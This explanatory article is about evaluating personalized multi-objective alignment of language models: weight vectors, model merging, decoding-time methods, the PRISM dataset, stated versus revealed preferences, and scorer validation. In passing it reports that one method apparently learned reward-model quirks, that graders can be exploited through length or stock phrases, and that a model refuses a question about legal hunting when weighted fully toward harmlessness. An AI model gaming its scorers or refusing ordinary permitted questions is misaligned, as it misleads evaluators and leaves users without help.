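# Evaluating whether personalized multi-objective alignment captures user preferences: metrics and protocols

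## What is being evaluated: models that adjust to a user's priorities

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first to continue text and then to answer people well, a step called alignment. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will pick, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

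The reward model usually learns from all users' comparisons together, which obscures disagreements between them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a simple example. One user prefers a formal answer to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and a reward model fitted to both rates the two answers about equally, which suits neither user. Personalized multi-objective alignment tries to avoid this by scoring responses separately on several qualities, such as thoroughness and brevity, and letting the balance between them vary by user. Evaluating such a system means checking whether each user would choose the balance it gives them.

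People seem to differ enough for this to matter. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a statistical model of choice to about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two language models. They then simulated a service that picks among ready-made responses from ten models. Picking by the prompt alone was predicted to beat the best single model 54% of the time, and picking by both the prompt and the user's tastes was predicted to beat it 65% of the time. The 65% figure assumes that each user's tastes are already known. When the service had to learn them from 40 comparisons, it closed 58% of the gap in predicted satisfaction between the two ways of picking.

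Commercial chatbots already offer a coarse version of this adjustment. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes settings for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each of which can be set to More, Default or Less. Research systems mostly use numbers instead of named levels.

### Objectives, scorers and weights

An objective is one quality on which responses can be better or worse. A scorer assigns a number to that quality. It can be a reward model, a rule such as a word count, or another language model with grading instructions. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) used one reward model for completeness and another for factuality to score news summaries. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 29 objectives for summaries of radiology reports.

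A weight vector states how much each objective counts for a user. It holds one number per objective, none of them negative, and the numbers sum to one. If a response scores r1 on the first objective, r2 on the second and so on up to rK, a user with weights w1 to wK values it at

w1\*r1 + w2\*r2 + ... + wK\*rK

This is the weighted sum, also called linear scalarization. Most of the methods below aim to maximize it for each user, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

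In this invented example, an assistant has two objectives, thoroughness and brevity, each with a scorer that gives a value from 0 to 1. One user, Ana, has a weight of 0.9 for thoroughness and 0.1 for brevity, and another, Ben, has the reverse. Both ask how to cook dried kidney beans, and the assistant could give any of four replies.

| Reply | Thoroughness | Brevity | Ana's weighted sum | Ben's weighted sum |
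|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guide | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| One paragraph | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One line | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Rambling reply | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Ana's best reply is the full guide (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83), and Ben's is the single line. Nobody should get the rambling reply, whatever their weights, because the one-paragraph reply is both more thorough and shorter. The other three replies make up the Pareto front because switching from one to another improves one objective and worsens the other. For someone with equal weights, the one-paragraph reply is best, scoring 0.60, while the guide and the single line each score 0.55.

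For a whole model, researchers average the scores over many prompts and plot one point per weight vector. The resulting front shows only the best trade-offs that their own training procedure reached. As Rame and colleagues point out, the true front for a real application is unknown. The weighted sum also assumes a fixed exchange rate between objectives. In Ana's case, it assumes she would always trade up to nine units of brevity for one more unit of thoroughness, however long the reply already is.

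### How to build a model that takes weights

A weight-conditioned model is a model, or a family of models, that takes a weight vector as input and changes its responses to match. The most direct way to get one is to run RLHF on the weighted sum once for every weight vector, but this takes a lot of compute. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports that covering eleven weight vectors for two objectives took about 102 GPU-hours with Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards. A real population of users would need a finer grid, because a small change in weights can substantially change the best model.

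Merging reduces training to one run per objective. Rame and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each objective from the same starting model, then took a weighted average of their parameters, the numbers inside the network. Ana's model would be 0.9 times the thoroughness specialist's parameters plus 0.1 times the brevity specialist's. They suggest that averaging works because fine-tuning moves each specialist only a short way from the shared start. In their experiments, a merged model generally scored at least as well on each objective as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. Lee and colleagues report that this method takes 18.5 GPU-hours on the same task. However, the weights apply to parameters rather than scores, so a 90/10 merge need not be the best merge for a person whose priorities are 90/10. Shen and colleagues stress that even a perfect estimate of someone's weights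 doesn't guarantee the intended trade-off in the merged model.

A third approach keeps the specialists separate and combines their predictions while generating the response. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each candidate a probability. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced multi-objective decoding, which raises each specialist's probability to the power of that objective's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product. Suppose the thoroughness specialist gives "First" a probability of 0.6 and "Boil" 0.1, while the brevity specialist gives them 0.2 and 0.7. With Ana's weights, "First" wins by 0.54 to 0.12. With Ben's, "Boil" wins by 0.58 to 0.22. In the paper's test with three equally weighted objectives, this method earned 12.8% more reward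 overall than merging. The drawback is that every specialist has to run for every token.

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model instead of specialists, prompting it with one objective at a time and mixing the resulting predictions. Partway through a response, it also shifts the weights towards whichever objective has fared worst so far, and a separate setting limits how far they can move from the user's own. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to judge the response against the user's weights or the adjusted ones. The user's weights seem the right choice, since the user asked for them.

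The simplest interface is the prompt, but a number in the prompt can mean different things in different methods. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains one model on examples with their scores written into the prompt, so a user who enters a high number is requesting a high score, not directly stating how important that objective is. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the weight vector in front of the prompt, but its training also penalizes gaps between the weights and the average scores, so a weight of 0.9 acts partly as a target.

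MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, takes priorities in plain English, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, an adversary keeps shifting the practice weight vectors towards those the model currently performs worst on. One model, using about 9 GPU-hours, matched or beat the eleven separately trained models, and MAESTRO had the largest hypervolume (a measure of the range and quality of the trade-offs on offer) on all three pairs of objectives tested. In sample responses to a question about which animals one can hunt for fun, the model lists deer, ducks and elk when all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about local laws and licences at equal weights, and refuses to answer when all the weight is on harmlessness. The harmlessness score cannot show whether a person who cares a great deal about harm would want that refusal.

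### Systems that expose no weights

All of these methods need someone to supply the weights, which people find hard. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who wants advice on a sensitive political topic and has to decide how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They use a small network to propose weights based on the prompt. This spares the user the work, but the network has no information about who is asking, so Ana and Ben would get the same weights for the same question.

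Other systems learn about the user without producing a weight vector. Luo and colleagues call this implicit personalization; in explicit personalization, the user or developer supplies the objectives and their weights. One implicit method is a personal reward model, which scores a response based on the user as well as the prompt and the response that an ordinary reward model considers. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) write this as r(x, y, u) in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*. The model learns from some of a user's past choices and should then predict the rest. A second method puts a written profile of the user in the prompt. A third trains a short string of numbers for each user and places it in front of every prompt. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the last two in *PRISM-X*, using profiles that GPT-4o wrote from each person's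 survey answers and past conversations, and strings of numbers learned from the same person's ratings.

These systems need less input from the user, but they also give an evaluator less to adjust. The evaluator can't raise a brevity weight by 0.1 and see how the response changes. The nearest equivalent is to swap Ben's profile for Ana's and compare the responses.

Shen and colleagues combine the two kinds of system by estimating a user's weights from choices between pairs of responses, then merging specialist models in those proportions. With 100 choices from each simulated user, the personalized merge beat an equal-weight merge in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. However, language models simulated nearly all the users, and in the main experiments the same model made a user's choices and judged the results.

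### Four claims to test

Researchers have no agreed way to evaluate any of this, as Xie and colleagues noted in 2025. Still, anyone who says that a system captures a user's preferences is making four claims:

1. The weights or profile represent the user.
2. The scorers measure what they name. (In a system without separate objectives, this applies to the personal reward model.)
3. The responses follow the weights or profile.
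4. The user prefers the result to a non-personal one.

Success on one claim does not imply success on the others. Suppose a pooled model, trained on everyone's preferences together, answers Ben's question about beans with the rambling reply, the personalized assistant gives him the single line, and he likes the single line better. All four claims may be true, but he could also prefer the single line if one of them were false. He may have chosen his weights in a hurry when his real ones are (0.5, 0.5). He would still prefer the single line to the rambling reply, by 0.55 to 0.40, and never learn that the paragraph would have suited him better. Or his weights may be right but the brevity scorer counts only sentences, so his "brief" answer is one sentence of ninety words. He may well prefer even that to the rambling reply. Or the assistant may send the single line to everybody. Ben would have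 no complaint, and only a test that includes Ana would expose the fault.

The fourth claim can also fail on its own. Suppose the weights are Ben's, the scorers are sound and the assistant follows the weights, but the single line gives the wrong boiling time. Neither objective covers accuracy, so the mistake lowers neither score and the weighted sum stays at 0.83. Ben nevertheless goes back to the rambling reply because it had the right time. Omitting accuracy is a serious problem because, as Fradkin and colleagues found, Arena's users valued it above every other attribute of a response.

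Published work reports similar failures. Lee and colleagues rescored existing responses from several methods, using reward models that had not been used in training. MAESTRO kept its lead, but the results for Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that Rewards-in-Context had learned the quirks of particular reward models rather than the qualities they were meant to measure. Luo and colleagues report a failure to follow the weights, in which a model given only a list of preferences in its prompt may strongly favor one and neglect another. The evidence that personalization benefits users is mixed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites studies in which personalized methods beat non-personalized ones and others in which the non-personalized methods did as well or better.

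### The PRISM dataset

Much of the evidence on whether stated weights represent the user comes from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person first used sliders, recorded from 0 to 100, to say how important it was that a language model be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held conversations on subjects of their own choosing. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to the rater's profile. Few datasets link a person's stated priorities to the same person's ratings, which is why later studies keep using PRISM. For one of these studies, PRISM-X, 530 of the participants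 came back two years later.

Nearly everyone in the survey wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average importance between 86 and 89, so those ratings do little to distinguish one user from another. Opinions varied much more on whether a model should reflect the user's own values. After each conversation, participants also rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of model. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with the survey ratings. They suggest that the topics, the models or the design of the task may be partly responsible, so the mismatch doesn't prove that people misreport their priorities.

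The sample is limited because all the participants spoke English and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. A more specific problem for Ana and Ben is that the researchers told the models to keep each response to 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. This discouraged the long answers that Ana wants.

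## Finding out what trade-offs a user makes

Before testing whether a model respects a user's trade-offs, an evaluator has to know what those trade-offs are. The evaluator can ask the user directly or infer them from the user's choices between responses. The two methods often give different results, as they did in PRISM, and it isn't obvious which to believe.

### Asking people what matters to them

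Importance ratings are the easiest method. The user sets a slider for each quality, and the evaluator divides each rating by the total to get a weight vector. If Ana rates thoroughness 90 and brevity 10, her weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

That division assumes that Ana knows what drives her judgments and that she means by "thorough" what the scorer measures. It also assumes she meant that one unit of thoroughness is worth nine of brevity, although she wasn't told that the slider set a trade-off.

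Sliders also separate priorities poorly, as the high ratings in PRISM showed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed the PRISM data for seven attributes. Dividing each attribute's average rating by the sum of the seven averages gives weights between 0.10 and 0.16, close to the 0.14 that each would have if all were weighted equally. Thirty-seven participants gave all seven attributes the same rating.

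A ranking forces users to put one objective first, but it doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. Someone who cares slightly more about thoroughness than brevity produces the same ranking as someone who cares much more about it. A written description can include exceptions, such as "keep it short unless I ask about medicine", but only if the user thinks to include them.

### Having people choose

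In a pairwise choice, Ana reads two responses and picks one. She doesn't have to name her priorities or put numbers on them, but the evaluator has to assume that the scored objectives include whatever influenced her choice. The method also takes more of her time, because she reads two full responses to give one answer.

Choices between ordinary responses are hard to interpret. Thorough replies tend to be long, so when Ana picks the longer one, she may want the detail or may just like long replies. Conjoint analysis, a method from market research, deals with this by varying the attributes independently. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher gives each attribute a few levels, builds options from different combinations of levels, and has people choose between them. Six attributes with four levels each make 4,096 combinations, so software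 selects a subset that still lets the researcher estimate each attribute's effect separately.

Brauner's survey platform allows at most six attributes with four levels each, because with more than six attributes, people tire quickly and the study needs many more participants. Some participants look at one or two attributes and ignore the rest, and this is a particular risk when the options appear in a table. Commercial conjoint software is expensive, so Brauner built a free alternative.

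The platform can have a language model write a short text for each combination. The same idea would work for chatbot replies, but a model asked for a shorter reply may also drop a safety warning, and some combinations, such as a fully thorough one-line answer, are impossible. An evaluator should therefore use scores of the finished replies instead of the requested levels. Conjoint designs also usually assume that the attributes' contributions are additive, as the weighted sum does.

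### Estimating weights from choices

The standard way to turn choices into weights is a logit model. It treats each choice as partly random, with the better option more likely to win. For two responses, A and B, and two objectives, the model is

d = b1 × (A's thoroughness − B's thoroughness) + b2 × (A's brevity − B's brevity)

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The coefficients b1 and b2 are specific to each user. To estimate Ana's, a computer tries different pairs of values and keeps the pair that makes her whole set of choices most probable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) fitted this kind of model to each participant's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney.

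Suppose Ana's coefficients are 3.0 for thoroughness and 1.0 for brevity. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Her exchange rate is three to one, so a gain of one unit of thoroughness makes up for a loss of three units of brevity. If response A scores 0.2 higher than B on thoroughness and 0.4 lower on brevity, then d = 3.0 × 0.2 − 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2, and she chooses A with probability 0.55.

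Normalizing the coefficients discards information about how consistently she chooses. A user with coefficients of 30 and 10 has the same weights and the same exchange rate, but d is 2.0, so this user picks A with probability 0.88. A weight-conditioned model would treat the two users identically. An evaluator should keep the original coefficients, because they show how predictable each user is.

The estimated weights also differ from the 0.9 and 0.1 that Ana stated. This makes no difference for the kidney beans, because the full guide is her best reply under both sets of weights. But a reply that is 0.1 better than another on thoroughness and 0.5 worse on brevity scores 0.04 higher under her stated weights and 0.05 lower under her fitted weights. A model that followed her stated weights perfectly would give her that reply, even though she would turn it down slightly more often than not.

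The fit can go wrong in several ways. If Ana never contradicts herself, larger coefficients always fit better, so the estimates grow without limit unless the evaluator penalizes large ones. The exchange rate also depends on the scorers' scales, so scoring brevity from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 would change it a hundredfold. Finally, a coefficient can be negative, which no weight vector allows. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of Arena's users prefer a response without a table to the same response with one. A system with a "uses tables" objective could at best give that objective a weight of zero for these users.

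A single exchange rate may also be too simple, because the effect of losing accuracy can depend on how accurate the response was to begin with. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model grade the accuracy of each Arena response from 0 to 10 and estimated the loss at each step. For an average user and prompt, making a response one standard deviation longer adds 0.39 to d. Dropping from 10 to 6 in accuracy subtracts 0.41, which nearly cancels that gain. The same four-point drop from 7 to 3 subtracts about 1.0, and offsetting it would take more than two and a half standard deviations of extra length.

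One person rarely makes enough choices to estimate many coefficients precisely, so researchers usually start from what they know about other users. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, the service began with the population's distribution of tastes and updated its estimate after each choice. After 10 comparisons, it had closed 29% of the gap between having no information about the user's tastes and having exact information, about half of what it had closed after 40. Learning real users' tastes would probably take longer, because the simulated users chose exactly as the fitted model assumes. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a related method that trains shared starting weights so that a few steps of adjustment on a new user's choices give a good personal fit.

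### When stated priorities and choices disagree

In the most detailed comparison so far, Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 PRISM participants gave to first replies. Each participant rated several replies to the same prompt, so the researchers could examine which features raised a reply's rating above the others'. They then checked whether people who placed an attribute higher among their priorities also rewarded it more in their ratings. The seven attributes were factuality, fluency, helpfulness, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints, and fit with the user's values.

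The answer depended on which of three ways they used to measure the attribute. The last column below comes from a model that includes all three measures. It gives the average rise in the reward for an attribute, in points on PRISM's 100-point rating scale, when a person's relative priority for that attribute rose by one standard deviation.

| Measure | Example for safety | Average link with stated priorities |
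|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Count of cautionary phrases, such as advice to seek professional help | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | Twelve text features, weighted to predict how safe people find a reply | 0.33 |
| Aggregate profile | How safe other participants found the model that wrote the reply | 0.85 |

The first measure showed no relationship between people's stated priorities and their ratings, but the last showed that people favored models that others saw as strong on the attributes they had called important. This link disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile of a different attribute, so it doesn't just reflect some models being better overall. The composites fell in between, but their results were not clearly distinguishable from those of either of the other measures.

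Some of the strongest influences on ratings were features not mentioned in the survey. Replies one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher, and those with more refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers were rated 2.1 points lower. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference.

The feedback participants could write after each conversation was a better guide to who liked long answers than the sliders, which revealed little. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their feedback on other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Their automatic rules caught only about a fifth of such requests, so the comments probably contain more information than the analysis used.

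Chen and colleagues also tested whether each person's weights were stable. They split every participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights in each half. The correlation between halves averaged 0.02. Because participants had a median of only six conversations each, the researchers then simulated ratings for the same people and replies, giving the simulated people known differences in taste. When these differences matched the size estimated from the real data, the two halves still correlated at no more than 0.04. Doubling the differences raised this to 0.13 at most. Six conversations are therefore too few to measure one person's weights, and the low correlation is little evidence about whether people differ.

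Fitting one statistical model to all participants did reveal lasting differences between them, especially in their taste for length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If tastes follow a bell curve, roughly 9% of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar replies. Fradkin and colleagues also found 9%, with different users and much longer replies. Neither figure includes everyone like Ben, since a person who values brevity may still pick the longer reply for its content.

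Information about the individual barely helped to predict choices. A pooled model using the features of the replies ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Adding a person's comments from other conversations raised that by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from any kind of personal information and the only one statistically distinguishable from zero. Even that gain is uncertain, because the researchers tried twelve additions or changes to the model without correcting for multiple comparisons. Adding slider ratings for the text features lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, and using weights fitted to the person's other conversations lowered it by 0.02. Replacing the simple pooled model with a more flexible one that used no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points. A personalized system may therefore beat a weak pooled model because it better models what everyone likes.

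Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, report a starker mismatch. They studied when people want help rather than what kind of answer they like. They had GPT-5 write 16 scenarios about work emails, covering every combination of urgent or not, hard or easy to write, important sender or not, and routine or novel. Fifty people each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the email in each pair for which they would rather have an AI draft the reply. The effort of writing the email predicted their choices, with a correlation of 0.60 across the scenarios. Urgency had a correlation of about zero, yet participants ranked it as the most important of the four factors.

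Lai and colleagues overstate this result by calling it a complete inversion. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with averages of 2.06 and 2.18, where 1 is most important. The correlations come from only 16 scenarios and combine everyone's choices, so people who want help with urgent emails could cancel out people who don't. The researchers also turned the rankings into weights of 40% for urgency and 30% for effort, a much wider gap than participants expressed. Those weights predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behavior. The behavioral weights had an advantage because they came from the same 750 comparisons used to test them.

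Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave right after a choice, but in 66% of their accounts at the end of the study. Lai and colleagues suggest that the share rose because urgent emails are easier to remember, and because a deadline sounds like a more professional reason for wanting help than avoiding effort.

### Why they disagree

When a user's stated priorities don't match their choices, the user may lack insight into their own judgments. The evaluator may also have measured the wrong thing, the user's priorities may shift from one request to the next, or there may be too few choices to tell. The remedy depends on the cause. If users lack insight, the evaluator should rely on their choices. If the measures are at fault, better scorers would help, but asking users again would not.

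Poor measurement explains much of the apparent lack of a link between stated priorities and ratings in PRISM. The same participants' priorities and ratings showed no link or a clear one depending on the measure used. Several text proxies were bad; cautionary phrases, for example, had almost no relation to how safe participants found a reply. But part of the improvement may come from averaging, because the aggregate profiles pool many people's opinions of a whole model, which removes noise present in a measure of a single reply.

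Lotteries allow a cleaner test of self-insight because their prizes and odds are exact. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's choices, another received the instructions, and both predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. Two past choices were enough for the model to predict as accurately as it did with the instructions.

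So poor insight or poor wording accounted for about three percentage points. Wording seems to be the larger problem, because instructions that an AI wrote in the participants' place worked about as well as the choices. Results also varied widely between participants. Choices worked better for about half of them, instructions for a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to pick which of the two agents would act for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance. An evaluator therefore can't rely on users to decide which method suits them. Lotteries are much simpler than chatbot replies, though, and the gap could be wider where people have more to put into words.

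Preferences also vary with context. In PRISM, length added about 1.7 more points to ratings in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. One person's taste for length varied as much between conversations as average tastes varied between people. A single weight vector for Ana can describe only her average taste, but she may want a long answer about beans and a short one about train times. Fradkin and colleagues face the same problem with Arena, where most votes can't be traced to a returning user, so an apparent difference between two people may partly be one person's change of mood.

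On this evidence, poor self-insight is the least well-supported explanation of the PRISM results, and short histories are a problem however much the other explanations contribute. The specificity of the question also seems to matter. Comments about length matched people's ratings better than priorities such as "factual" or "helpful" did, so asking Ana how long an answer she wants is probably more useful than asking how much she values brevity.

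### Asking the same question twice

Choices are a useful standard only if people would make them again. Evaluators measure this consistency, called test-retest reliability, by repeating a question later and counting how often the answer stays the same.

Some disagreement between Ana's two answers to the same comparison is inevitable. If she picks response A with probability p each time, her answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For the pair where she picks A with probability 0.55, that is 0.505, so she would contradict herself about half the time without changing her mind. At a probability of 0.9, she would still contradict herself 18% of the time.

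Studies with actual chatbot replies are small. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again, with their earlier answers hidden. They reversed their "slightly better" judgments so often that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. This makes the test more reliable but also easier, and it removes many of the close calls, which are the most informative about a person's exact exchange rate.

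The larger studies are about other decisions. Keswani and colleagues analyzed the answers of 404 people who chose between kidney patients in three to five sessions. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Depending on the pair, an average of 6–20% of answers differed from the person's usual answer, and the figure was lowest when nearly all the facts favored the same patient. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports similar figures, 10–18%, for controversial cases that people judged ten times over two weeks.

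Respondents were less consistent in *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, where they chose between two packages of care or neither. Only 58% of choices were the same when the question was repeated. PRISM-X is unusual in checking consistency over two years.

The form of the question also affects the result. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer when asked twice whether they would want a test. When asked how much they would pay, 58% chose the same price band both times and 33% gave the same exact amount. This is only a weak reason to prefer choices to sliders, because nearly everyone wanted the test, which made agreement on that question likely. *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*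 found weak agreement for a rating scale and for two methods based on trade-offs, and none was clearly better than the others.

An unstable answer can also mean the person's priorities have changed. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that a person's models agreed somewhat less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely more on the factor they cared about most, which could mean they had made up their minds or were getting tired. Others kept changing their priorities, and a personal model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for them than for the most stable group. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show why someone's answers changed, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

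Some people may have no preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses the survey-research term "non-attitudes" for answers that people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers are unstable over time and don't predict what the person will do. Many judgments are sound, according to the paper, especially when one response is clearly better. But fitting a weight vector to non-attitudes would give the evaluator precise numbers for a preference that doesn't exist. An evaluator can easily check for non-attitudes by repeating a few questions.

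### Choosing which questions to ask

A user will answer only a limited number of questions, so an evaluator may want to pick the most informative ones. Active learning does this by using the answers so far to choose each new question, usually one whose answer is hard to predict.

However, a question with an unpredictable answer may still reveal little about a user's weights. Given Ana's coefficients of 3.0 and 1.0, a reply that is better by 0.2 on thoroughness and worse by 0.6 on brevity has an even chance of winning. So does one that is better by 0.02 and worse by 0.06. Suppose the evaluator doesn't know whether Ana's real weights are the fitted 0.75 and 0.25 or the stated 0.9 and 0.1, which correspond to coefficients of 3.6 and 0.4. Under the stated weights, the first reply would win with probability 0.62 and the second with probability 0.51. Telling the two sets of weights apart would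 therefore take a huge number of repetitions of the second question, but far fewer of the first. Good questions combine large differences that roughly cancel out.

Unfortunately, people also answer such questions least consistently. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that active learning can amplify the effects of noisy answers. A careless early choice shifts the estimate of the user's preferences, which determines what the user sees next. Fradkin and colleagues' simulated service limits this risk by always pairing a response from the model currently estimated to be best for the user with one from another model chosen at random.

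Questions picked this way shouldn't also be used to test the finished system. Even a perfect model of Ana would predict her choice correctly only about half the time on pairs she finds equally good, so the evaluator needs a separate set of pairs drawn at random.

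## Checking that each scorer measures its objective

Every later calculation uses the scorers' numbers, so none of them can reveal a scorer's mistake. If the brevity scorer counts sentences, Ben's ninety-word sentence gets a high brevity score, and the model appears to have followed his weights. The weights estimated from his choices would be wrong too.

A scorer that rates every reply 0.1 too high does little harm, because it still ranks the replies correctly and raises all of Ben's weighted sums by the same amount. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant offset like this to show that an inaccurate scorer need not mislead. The worst errors depend on something a model can learn to produce, such as extra length or a stock phrase. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic scoring and concluded that whether a model can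 exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

### Agreement with people on one objective

To check the brevity scorer, the evaluator asks people to rate only the brevity of a sample of replies, then compares their ratings with the scores. The sample should come from the systems under test and range from terse to rambling. Several people should rate each reply, because their agreement with each other shows how well a scorer could be expected to do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had language models grade student essays. On four sets of English essays, the best model's correlation with a human grader was between 0.51 and 0.69, while a second human grader's was between 0.62 and 0.77. A correlation of 0.6 may therefore be close to the best available.

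The evaluator has to check the scorer for each objective, since the same model can grade one well and another badly. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared two models' grades for news summaries with experts' ratings. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, relevance and consistency with the source, but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency. One possible reason is that the instructions mentioned formatting problems and every summary was in lowercase. When the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' ratings from the models' internal activations, agreement on fluency rose to 0.56 and 0.60. So a model that grades badly when asked directly may still be a good basis for a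 trained scorer.

Correlation also doesn't show how harsh a grader is. The twelve models in Sunkavalli's study had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with human scores on Portuguese essays, but the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. This gap cancels out if one model grades every system, but not if the grader changes partway through. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average grade by 133 points. Evaluators should therefore use the same version throughout, or regrade a fixed set of replies after each update. Averaging repeated grades reduces random variation but doesn't make the grades more accurate.

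A model grader's prompt is part of the scorer, so changing the prompt calls for a new check. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that more detailed prompts could make model graders less lenient by 28.9 percentage points.

For scorers that only pass or fail a reply, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting wrong passes and wrong failures separately for each criterion. A harmlessness scorer that passes dangerous replies needs a different fix from one that fails safe ones.

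The ratings used to check a scorer have to come from people. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained separate scorers for qualities such as empathy and conciseness on GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments. An empathy scorer that predicts those judgments accurately has learned GPT-3.5-Turbo's idea of empathy, which may differ from the users'.

### Separating one objective from another

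An accuracy scorer might actually measure thoroughness and still agree with people's accuracy ratings, because accurate replies also tend to be thorough. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised a check for this problem, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which shows the correlations among measurements of several traits by several methods. Here the traits are objectives, and the methods are human ratings and automatic scores. The correlations below are invented, and those between a scorer and people's ratings of the same objective are in bold.

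| | People: thoroughness | People: brevity | People: accuracy | Scorer: thoroughness | Scorer: brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: brevity | −0.50 | | | | |
| People: accuracy | 0.30 | −0.10 | | | |
| Scorer: thoroughness | **0.70** | −0.45 | 0.35 | | |
| Scorer: brevity | −0.40 | **0.75** | −0.05 | −0.50 | |
| Scorer: accuracy | 0.60 | −0.35 | **0.45** | 0.80 | −0.40 |

The brevity scorer does well because its correlation with people's brevity ratings is 0.75, and its next strongest correlation with any human rating is −0.40. The accuracy scorer fails because it correlates more strongly with people's thoroughness ratings (0.60) than with their accuracy ratings (0.45). A user who gave accuracy a high weight would get longer replies than they wanted. An evaluator who checked only the correlation with accuracy ratings might have called the scorer mediocre but usable.

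*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) required each matching correlation in this kind of table to exceed the others in its row and column by more than 0.40 on average. If we ignore signs and use only the correlations between scorers and people, the margin is 0.44 for brevity, 0.25 for thoroughness and 0.11 for accuracy. The rule is probably too strict for thoroughness, because people's own ratings show that it conflicts with brevity. It makes more sense to compare the correlations among the scorers with those among people's ratings. The thoroughness and brevity scores correlate at −0.50, the same as people's ratings, but the thoroughness and accuracy scores correlate at 0.80, compared with 0.30 for people's ratings.

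### The halo effect

One possible cause of that 0.80 is a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the rating of every attribute. A grader impressed by a detailed reply may rate it as accurate without checking the facts. Psychologists have documented the effect in human raters since 1920.

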